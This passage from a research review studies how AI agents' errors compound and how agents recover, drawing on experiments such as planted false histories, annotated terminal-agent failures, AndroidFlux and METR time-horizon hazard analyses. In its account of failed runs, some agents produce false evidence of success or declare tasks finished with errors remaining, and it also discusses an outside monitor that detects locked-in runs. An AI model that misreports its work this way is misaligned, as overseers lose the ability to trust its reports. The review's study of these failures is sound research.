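The clean-looking history led to worse results than the original one. An agent has little reason to recheck an entry it reads is complete, but this doesn't explain why more of the loss came from other entries. The truthful note also came from the user, while the false record appeared as the agent's own action, so their apparent source may explain some of the difference.

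Tool feedback doesn't necessarily reveal such errors, because a tool may confirm only that it carried out the request. In the runs that supplied the starting points, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of those tasks, the grid still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed saving.

Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the tool's message and the state of the database separately, in a simulated set of everyday apps called AppWorld. After an agent wrote to a database, they either kept the change or undid it, and the tool reported either success or failure. The same two models then continued the task, with these success rates:

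| | Tool reported success | Tool reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change was in the database | 48.8% | 38.5% |
| Change was missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

False reports of failure and false reports of success both did harm. When the original call had added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. If the record were a refund, the customer would receive the money twice.

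## Which early errors agents repair

An agent can repair an early error only if something it can read reveals the error, it checks that evidence and acts on it, and whatever it has already done can be reversed. If the refund agent misreads 3 April as 4 March, the emailed receipt reveals the mistake, but the agent has to open the receipt to notice. By then it may have closed the case, which the shop can reopen, or sent money to the wrong customer, which the shop may never get back.

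Annotated logs show how often each condition holds in practice, but finding out what would have happened under a different condition requires an experiment that starts agents from the same bad position and changes only that condition.

### When the decisive error occurs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of annotated failures in *Failure as a Process*. They collected 3,843 runs of coding agents that work by typing commands into a terminal, using seven models in three harnesses. They kept 1,794 complete, valid runs, which covered 89 tasks and more than 63,000 steps. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed every failed run and settled the labels.

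In each failed run, the annotators marked three steps: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure; lock-in, after which the agent made no correct recovery; and the first visible sign that something had gone wrong.

| | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of run | 27 |

Agents usually had less time to repair an error than the gap between steps 7 and 12 suggests. The median delay between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no delay. But 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

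In a typical failed run, the decisive error comes in the first quarter, partly because the run continues for so long afterwards. Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after the failure was locked in. In 24%, the agent spent a median of 21 more steps trying to fix the wrong problem, and in 15% it repeated the same failing approach for a median of 17 steps. In 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result, and in the remaining 15% it mostly produced false evidence of success.

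Lock-in doesn't prove that repair was impossible, because Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they saw no recovery. In one of their examples, an agent's command to move into a code repository's folder failed at step 2 without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, but the version-control program Git didn't report that the folder wasn't a repository until step 23. Copying the finished pages into the right folder might still have saved the task, so lock-in here seems to mark the point where the agent stopped questioning whether it was in the right folder. Restarts from lock-in, as in ReplayRCA, would show how many such runs an agent could still complete.

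### Hidden errors and ignored evidence

For 21 steps of the website run, the agent read nothing that revealed the mistake. More often, agents ignore, forget or misread information they have or could have checked. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to such failures, 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill, and most of the rest to obstacles in the environment. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption.

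One agent, for example, had to create a shared folder and a user group. It typed both commands on one line, joined so that the group command would run only if the folder command succeeded, and put "sudo", which requests administrator rights, before the group command. The response was "sudo: not found", which implied that the folder already existed. The agent concluded instead that it lacked permission to create the folder, and eventually built it somewhere else.

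Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed runs had a response before lock-in. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on what it sees, and they recommend limiting how long agents spend on a repair. Both ideas are plausible, but the comparisons behind them are observational. Agents in successful runs have the whole run to respond because those runs never lock in, whereas the count for a failed run stops at lock-in, often before the first visible sign. Repair times have a similar problem, because a successful repair ends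 as soon as it works, while a failed one can continue until the run ends. Failed attempts would therefore tend to be longer even if a time limit didn't help.

In one part of the study, the researchers varied what an outside monitor could see, not what the agent could see. The monitor, a second model, read the beginning of a run and judged whether it had already locked in. It caught 18.2% of locked-in runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. The gain was largest for errors in which the agent had neglected a stated requirement, where the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. A command that neglects a requirement can still run normally, so the error is visible only to a reader who knows the requirement. Even with the requirements, the monitor rarely gave a warning before lock-in.

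### State-changing and read-only steps

Software can always delete text from an agent's context, but it can undo only some of the agent's actions, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether failures are concentrated in actions that change the outside world. They divided the steps of τ-bench runs into state-changing actions, such as canceling a booking, and read-only actions, such as looking up a booking. Only 14–18% of steps were state-changing.

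They define a decisive deviation by comparing a run $\tau'$ with a successful run $\tau^\star$ of the same task. If $t$ is the first step at which the two runs take different actions, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the deviation at $t$ is decisive when

$$Z(\tau^\star) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau') = 1$$

Under this definition, the first difference counts as the cause of the failure even if it was harmless. In the failed Django run described earlier, the cause would be the agent's narrower search instead of the misplaced code.

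The statistical test avoids this problem by using only counts. With $M$ for the number of state-changing actions in a run and $N$ for the number of read-only ones, it measures how far each count is from the count in the reference run:

$$d_{\text{mut}} = |M(\tau') - M(\tau^\star)|, \qquad d_{\text{non}} = |N(\tau') - N(\tau^\star)|$$

For each kind of mismatch, a logistic regression then estimates an odds ratio, the factor by which one extra or missing action multiplies the odds of success.

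| | Retail, state-changing | Retail, read-only | Airline, state-changing | Airline, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time with no mismatches has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, one state-changing mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.35, lowering them to 1.4. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the success rate falls to 1.4/2.4, or about 58%. One read-only mismatch leaves the success rate at almost 80%.

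For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, one state-changing mismatch lowers the success rate from 80% to 14%, while one read-only mismatch lowers it from 80% to 76%. By this estimate, it would take about 15 read-only mismatches to lower the odds of success as much as one state-changing mismatch.

The contrast is very large, but some of it comes from how τ-bench scores runs. The benchmark checks the final database, so an extra cancellation or a missing refund will usually count as a failure by definition. The regression also can't show where an error began. If the refund agent misreads a date during a lookup and refuses the refund, the run is missing a state-changing action, but the mistake happened at a read-only step. Some failures produce no mismatch, such as when an agent closes the case instead of issuing the refund, because it takes one state-changing action either way.

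### Checking before an action

Cuadron and colleagues also tested a helper model that checked each action before the agent carried it out. If the action would change something, the helper reminded the agent of the relevant rules and asked the user, simulated by another model, to confirm. It also filtered old text out of the context. In one illustration, a customer wants to change a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow to be changed, and the agent is about to cancel it instead. When the helper asks for confirmation, the customer decides to keep the ticket.

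These were the success rates on a version of τ-bench in which the researchers had corrected errors in the tasks:

| | Airline, no safeguards | Airline, safeguards | Retail, no safeguards | Retail, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

With Qwen3-Thinking on the airline tasks, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points alone, and together they added about 21. On the retail tasks, either one alone did slightly better than both together. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has no user to ask, reminders raised the same model's score from 42.6% to 45.1%.

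The confirmations bring in evidence from someone who knows what the customer wants before the agent does something it may be unable to undo. The experiment didn't include the same checks before read-only steps, so it can't show that state-changing steps are the best place for them. But checking only state-changing steps limits the demands on the user, who has to answer at only about one step in six.

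A harness also needs to distinguish tools that change something from tools that only read. MCP lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, but the specification warns against trusting labels from an untrusted source (*Can You Undo It?*, 2026).

Interrupting an agent can also cause a run that was going well to fail, as the refresh experiments in ALFWorld showed. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports the same trade-off. Interventions lowered the success rate by 0 to 26 points on tasks that agents usually completed. On ALFWorld, where the agents often failed, interventions raised it by 2.8 points.

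### The same broken phone for different agents

An agent may repair many of its errors because it is good at repair or because its errors are easy to fix, and logs alone can't show which. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave many agents the same errors. They took recorded runs on a simulated Android phone, found the first error in each and restored the phone to its state just after that error. A different agent then took over, with a summary of the earlier steps that was presented as its own history and didn't hint that anything was wrong. To succeed, it had to repair the error and finish the task.

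The larger of their two test sets has 312 errors that a language model identified. These are the success rates for five of the agents, three of which run on Gemini Flash 3.0:

| | From the beginning | From just before the error | From just after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.2% | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 in FinalRun | 68.3% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 in MobileRun | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
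| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the error itself. The error lowered the score of GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, by 13 points, and the others' scores by 2 to 4. FinalRun scored 29 points lower when it started after the error than when it started from the beginning, but 25 of those points were lost because it took over another agent's half-finished run.

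MobileRun, a harness that prompts the model to reassess the screen and revise its plan, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's recovery rate from 39.7% to 67.0%. On the other test set, which has 80 human-checked errors, it raised the rate from 27.5% to 67.5%. Reasoning before each action lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's recovery rate on those 80 errors from 41.3% to 27.5% but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 27.5% to 45.0%.

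The kind of error may also affect whether an agent repairs it. In an execution error, the agent has the right plan but carries out a step badly, for example by entering a time of 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35. In a direction error, the step works but leads away from the goal. For example, one agent needed 29 October, which was already on the screen, but moved the calendar to November. Lim and colleagues suggest that execution errors are easier to repair because the agent can just redo the step, whereas to repair a direction error it has to realize that its route is wrong.

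The evidence for this is indirect. Agents recovered most often when the errors came from models that made many execution errors. For example, harnesses such as MobileRun recovered from 69% of Gemini Flash 3.0's errors, but from only 17% of those by Qwen3-VL-2B, which made more direction errors. However, each model's errors came from a different set of 9 to 17 tasks, so some sets may have been harder.

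### Going back or carrying on

Lim and colleagues compared the value of rewinding with that of a good next action. To rewind, they restored the phone to its state just before the error and let the agent try again. To test the next action, they left the error in place and made the agent's next move for it, using a move from a recovery attempt that later succeeded or from one that later failed. The table shows the gains in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over 18 agents.

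| Steps before the error | Just before the error, compared with just after | Good next action, compared with a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +8.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | +7.7 | +7.6 |
| 7 or more | +3.4 | +5.9 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that rewinding works better for early errors and a good next action works better for late ones. The shift between the table's two columns from early to late errors is fairly well established, at 12.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 20.8). But the columns have different baselines, because they measure rewinding against leaving the agent alone after the error and the good action against a bad one. The table therefore can't show which remedy would help more in a given run.

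Early errors did more harm than late ones in this test. The simple recovery model from earlier predicts the opposite, because an agent has more steps left to repair an early error. The late errors may have come from tasks that agents usually fail anyway, where an error does less harm, and chance could explain some of the difference. The test includes only errors that an agent could still repair, which excludes permanent failures such as a mistaken payment.

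A researcher can return a simulated phone to an earlier state, but an agent on a real computer usually has to recover from an error by itself. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Lost in Recovery*, using agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. They first gave a model called EvoCUA-32B up to five new attempts at each of 83 tasks it had failed. Some attempts started from the beginning and others from a restored point partway through the failed run. Every way of choosing a restored point gave a higher success rate than starting over, especially when the model had only one or two attempts.

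They then pushed agents one or five steps off course and tested whether the agents could restore the earlier state on their own. The software checked this by replaying the remaining actions of a successful run and testing whether they still completed the task. This catches changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file. Without instructions to go back, even the best agents seldom restored the earlier state, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions raised the restoration rate by 17.9 percentage points on average.

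Agents can repair an error without returning to their earlier state, so the low rates without instructions don't mean that they can't repair errors. For example, an agent can correct a misspelled file name by renaming the file and carrying on. AndroidFlux counts any route to a finished task as recovery, and its agents recovered far more often.

Agents' attempts to return to an earlier state had little effect on their success at whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% with these attempts, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and chance could explain both changes. Still, EvoCUA-32B did better when software restored the state for it, which suggests that the problem was its own attempts to go back. Agents sometimes acted as if they had reached the intended state when they had not fully done so. For example, one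 scrolled to find a font in a menu that was no longer on the screen.

A perfect restoration can cause a similar problem if the agent keeps its notes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that notes about the abandoned attempt may no longer be true. For example, a note that the agent has saved a file becomes false once the software removes the file.

### Errors that have spread over several rounds

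*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) compared fresh errors with older ones. In each of its 10,626 test cases, an agent was partway through a plan in which some tool calls could run in parallel and others depended on earlier results. The error occurred in the latest round of calls in the easier cases, while in the harder ones earlier errors had persisted over several rounds or been followed by new ones. The agent had to work out what was wrong and revise the plan, and another model scored its work out of 100.

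| | Score, latest round | Score, several rounds | Tasks completed, latest round | Tasks completed, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 44.7 | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.0 | 36.9 | 89.3% | 88.8% |

Agents were worse at handling errors that had spread, and the older models' performance fell the most. But the completion rate fell by no more than 1.5 points for any of the 17 models and settings tested.

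The older errors mostly made runs longer. Guan and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B's efficiency by dividing the minimum number of rounds a task needs by the number the agent took, counting failures as zero. The average score fell from 0.37 after fresh errors to 0.30 after older ones, while the completion rate stayed between 91% and 92%. Successful runs therefore took very roughly two and a half times the minimum number of rounds after a fresh error and three times after an older one.

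Unnecessary tool calls were the hardest errors to diagnose. GPT-4o mini scored 32 at diagnosing them and 57 at diagnosing wrong parameter values. A wrong value often produces an error message, while an unnecessary call usually appears to work. In this benchmark, where a language model simulates the tools, an unnecessary call mostly wastes time.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an error's age, because the harder cases often contain more errors as well as older ones. A cleaner test would plant a single error and vary only how many rounds pass before the agent sees evidence of it. Xiao and colleagues came close to this by delaying refreshes in ALFWorld.

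## What success rates at different task lengths show

Success rates on tasks of different lengths are another, less direct source of evidence on whether errors compound. Agents should do worse on long tasks than their results on short ones predict if they become more error-prone as they work, and better if they become steadier. Researchers have drawn both conclusions from the same data.

### Timing tasks on humans

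The data come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds, while the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts became each task's length. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR later expanded the set to 228 tasks.

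For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate. With $t$ for the human time a task takes,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula doesn't include the time the agent spends, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

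By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test set had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks.

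METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The hazard rate analyses below all use METR's earlier data.

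### A constant hazard rate

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, offers a way to interpret these success rates. The survival curve $S(t)$ is the chance that something has not failed by time $t$, and the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far:

$$\text{hazard}(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks that take a human one hour and 76% of tasks that take a human 70 minutes. If we treat these success rates as a survival curve, 5% of the runs that survive the first hour fail in the next ten minutes. These minutes measure the agent's progress through the task by how long a human would take to do the same work.

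Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this hazard is constant. The success rate then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon $h$ as its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under the formula $p^n$, with each minute of human work counted as a step, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

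Under the exponential model, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the model predicts 80% reliability on 44-minute tasks, 90% on 21-minute tasks and 99% on 2-minute tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third, given the noise. Judged by eye, the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer.

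Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are therefore not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The shape of the curve doesn't show that agents recover poorly, because the success rate also fell almost exponentially in the earlier recovery model with permanent failure, where the agent repaired four out of five errors.

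Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also offered another explanation, that the human curve combines people of different ability and the more able ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

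### The case for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ = 1, rises if $\kappa$ is larger and falls if it is smaller. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The effect of $\kappa$ is easiest to see by giving three agents the same 50% horizon:

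| Length of task | Constant hazard ($\kappa$ = 1) | $\kappa$ = 0.6 | $\kappa$ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard makes the agent less reliable on short tasks and more successful on very long ones than a constant hazard would. Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons also suggest a falling hazard, because they are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. On a Weibull curve, a four- to sixfold gap corresponds to a $\kappa$ between 0.63 and 0.82.

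Hamilton concluded that models don't accumulate errors or get worse as they go, and that humans correct their errors better than models do. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but $\kappa$ showed no clear relation to a model's size or accuracy. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model.

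The choice of curve is far from settled. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted seven others better, because the two nearly coincide where most of the data are. They diverge at high reliability, and Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives. Hamilton also warns that METR's data hardly separate a task's length from its difficulty, which is the basis of the next objection.

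### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

A success-rate curve fitted across many tasks combines how the risk of failure changes during a task with how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such a curve can't separate the two. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's hazard is constant within each group, with a half-life of 8 hours on easy tasks and 1 hour on hard tasks.

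| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

If every task had the same constant hazard, going from four hours to eight would square the overall success rate, lowering it from 38% to 15%. In the mixture, it falls only to 25%. Read as a survival curve, the last column implies that 29% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 9% of those still going after seven hours fail in the eighth. The agent seems to become more reliable during a run, even though its hazard is constant within each task, because hardly any runs on hard tasks last seven hours and the later part of the curve describes almost entirely easy tasks.

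Zhao proved more generally that any METR-style curve with $\beta$ of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. The same curve can also come from a mixture in which the hazard *rises* within every task, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. On METR's curve, $\beta$ is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is in Kwa and colleagues' results. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53, which looks like a strongly falling hazard.

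METR's tasks of similar length vary widely in how often a model succeeds on them. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six runs of a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that, across 26 models, all the runs ended the same way in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the success rate depended only on the model and the task's length.

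### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the single-run curve lacks. Zhao uses the chance that two runs both succeed, which is pass^k with $k$ = 2. (In the formulas below, $k$ instead stands for the shape of the hazard within a task.)

In Zhao's basic model, a task with difficulty $Z$ has the success rate $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. Two independent runs double the exponent:

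$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

So two runs of a task of length $t$ are as likely to both succeed as one run of an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This holds for every value of $Z$, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks. The factor is 2 if the hazard is constant and smaller if the hazard rises during a task. It is larger than 2 if the hazard falls, because the later part of the task adds less risk.

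The two-group example shows the difference. The fourth column below is for the case where all tasks of a given length are equally difficult and the hazard actually falls within each task, at the rate needed to produce the same single-run success rates.

| Task length | One run succeeds | Two runs succeed, easy and hard tasks | Two runs succeed, equally difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 55% | 50% |
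| 2 hours | 55% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 25% | 15% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 13% | 6% |

In the mixture, the two-run success rate at each task length equals the one-run rate at twice that length, so the factor is 2 and the hazard is constant. With equally difficult tasks, the two-run rate at four hours is 15%. The one-run rate falls to 15% only at about 14 hours, so the factor is 3.5, which correctly indicates a falling hazard.

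### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. For each model, Zhao estimated $1/k$, which is above 1 if the hazard falls and below 1 if it rises.

No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard: across 626 combinations of model and method, the 95% interval for $1/k$ never lay entirely above 1. Many intervals included values on both sides of 1, so these results alone don't rule out a falling hazard.

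Zhao defines leading models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Many of the intervals for these models lay entirely below 1. In the newer release, the estimate for GPT-5 was 0.46, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.76. Two GPT-5 runs were therefore as likely to succeed as one run on tasks only about 1.4 times as long. The table shows how many leading models had intervals entirely below 1.

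| Data included | 170-task release | 228-task release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | Not possible | 0 of 6 |

The second row deals with runs that share a cause of failure. If METR starts two runs together and a server fault stops both, the task looks harder than it is, and the agreement between the runs lowers $1/k$. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, but this doesn't protect against a cause that affects several batches. The remaining correlation would have to be large, at least 0.26 in the newer release and 0.57 in the older one, to bring a leading model's estimate back to a constant hazard. Zhao also found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but that check would have missed a correlation of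 0.1 about nine times in ten.

The last two rows are harder to explain. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human timing and relied on an expert's value instead. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when the timed tasks and the others are analysed separately. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to 1. The median $1/k$ across models was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for the rest. Combining the two kinds of task may therefore have produced some of the apparent rise. Random errors in the human times would instead have hidden a rise.

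### Rising risk or uneven difficulty

Zhao's test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Suppose half of the four-hour tasks in the example are hard, but three quarters of the eight-hour ones are. The one-run rate at eight hours is then 13% instead of 25%. The two-run rate at four hours is still 25%, but the one-run rate now falls to 25% somewhere between four and eight hours. The factor is therefore less than 2, so the hazard appears to rise even though it is constant in every task.

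Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and compared that with how long the task took people. Estimated difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. This suggests that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

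The curve is probably flat between 2 and 30 minutes because METR's 20-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for models as its 3-minute ones. Read as a survival curve, the flat stretch would mean that agents face almost no risk of failing from minute 2 to minute 30 and then start failing again, which would be odd. The way METR assembled its tasks affects the curve elsewhere too. Kwa and colleagues note that success rates jump between the tasks of less than a minute, which they wrote as single steps, and the longer ones, which come from a different collection.

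Tasks that an agent always or never completes create another problem. If all tasks were like that, two runs would succeed exactly as often as one, and $1/k$ would be zero. Zhao's method would then indicate an extremely steep rise in the hazard, even if every failure came from a missing skill rather than from how long the agent had been working. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours partly fit this pattern.

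Zhao accepts that the data fit both readings. A $k$ above 1 may mean that the risk rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. Choosing the first reading requires assuming that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that continues. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length.

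### From task length to disturbances

METR's agents all worked on unaltered tasks, so these curves are only indirect evidence about compounding. METR also scores only the final result, so a fatal error in the first minute counts the same as one in the last. The "hazard in the second hour" comes from comparing one-hour tasks with different tasks that take two hours. The experiments that planted errors in a model's history provide direct evidence that errors cause further errors, and the annotated terminal runs show more directly when failures begin.

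The shape of the hazard would still matter for predicting the effect of a lasting change. Suppose a new data format doubles an agent's accumulated risk on every task. In Zhao's model, that squares the success rate on each task, just as requiring two successful runs does, and the 50% horizon shrinks by the factor $2^{1/k}$. A two-hour horizon would fall to one hour with a constant hazard, but only to about 87 minutes with Zhao's estimate for GPT-5. If the hazard within tasks fell as steeply as a $\kappa$ of 0.6 implies, the horizon would drop to 38 minutes. A measured drop in an agent's horizon is therefore hard to convert into a change in risk without knowing $k$.

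### The same task at several lengths

Zhao proposes separating these explanations by running the same task at several lengths, several times each, and planting errors in some runs. For instance, an agent could reconcile a shop's refund records in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's total. Shorter versions would stop after two or four stages.

Suppose the agent completes all eight stages 41% of the time. It should complete the four-stage version 64% of the time if its hazard is constant, 80% if the hazard is rising ($k$ = 2), and 53% if it is falling ($k$ = 0.5). Because each task is compared with a shorter version of itself, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't look like a falling hazard. The experimenter would also need to vary the order of the stages where possible, since later stages could be harder.

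The planted errors would then show why the hazard changes. The experimenter would alter the total after stage two in half of the runs, then score each later stage in every run by whether the agent handled its input correctly. If the agent made more new mistakes in the altered runs than in the unaltered ones, that would indicate self-conditioning. If it found and corrected the total, that would be recovery. If later stages went equally well in both groups but the agent failed on some sets of records far more often than on others, differences in difficulty would be the better explanation.

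Sinha and colleagues' running sums and Serval's ledgers come close to this design, but they use simple, repetitive tasks. METR chooses tasks that don't split easily into independent pieces, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An experimenter could shorten such a task by starting agents from a saved point in a successful run. But those agents would then be continuing another agent's work, and in AndroidFlux that alone lowered one agent's score by 25 points.
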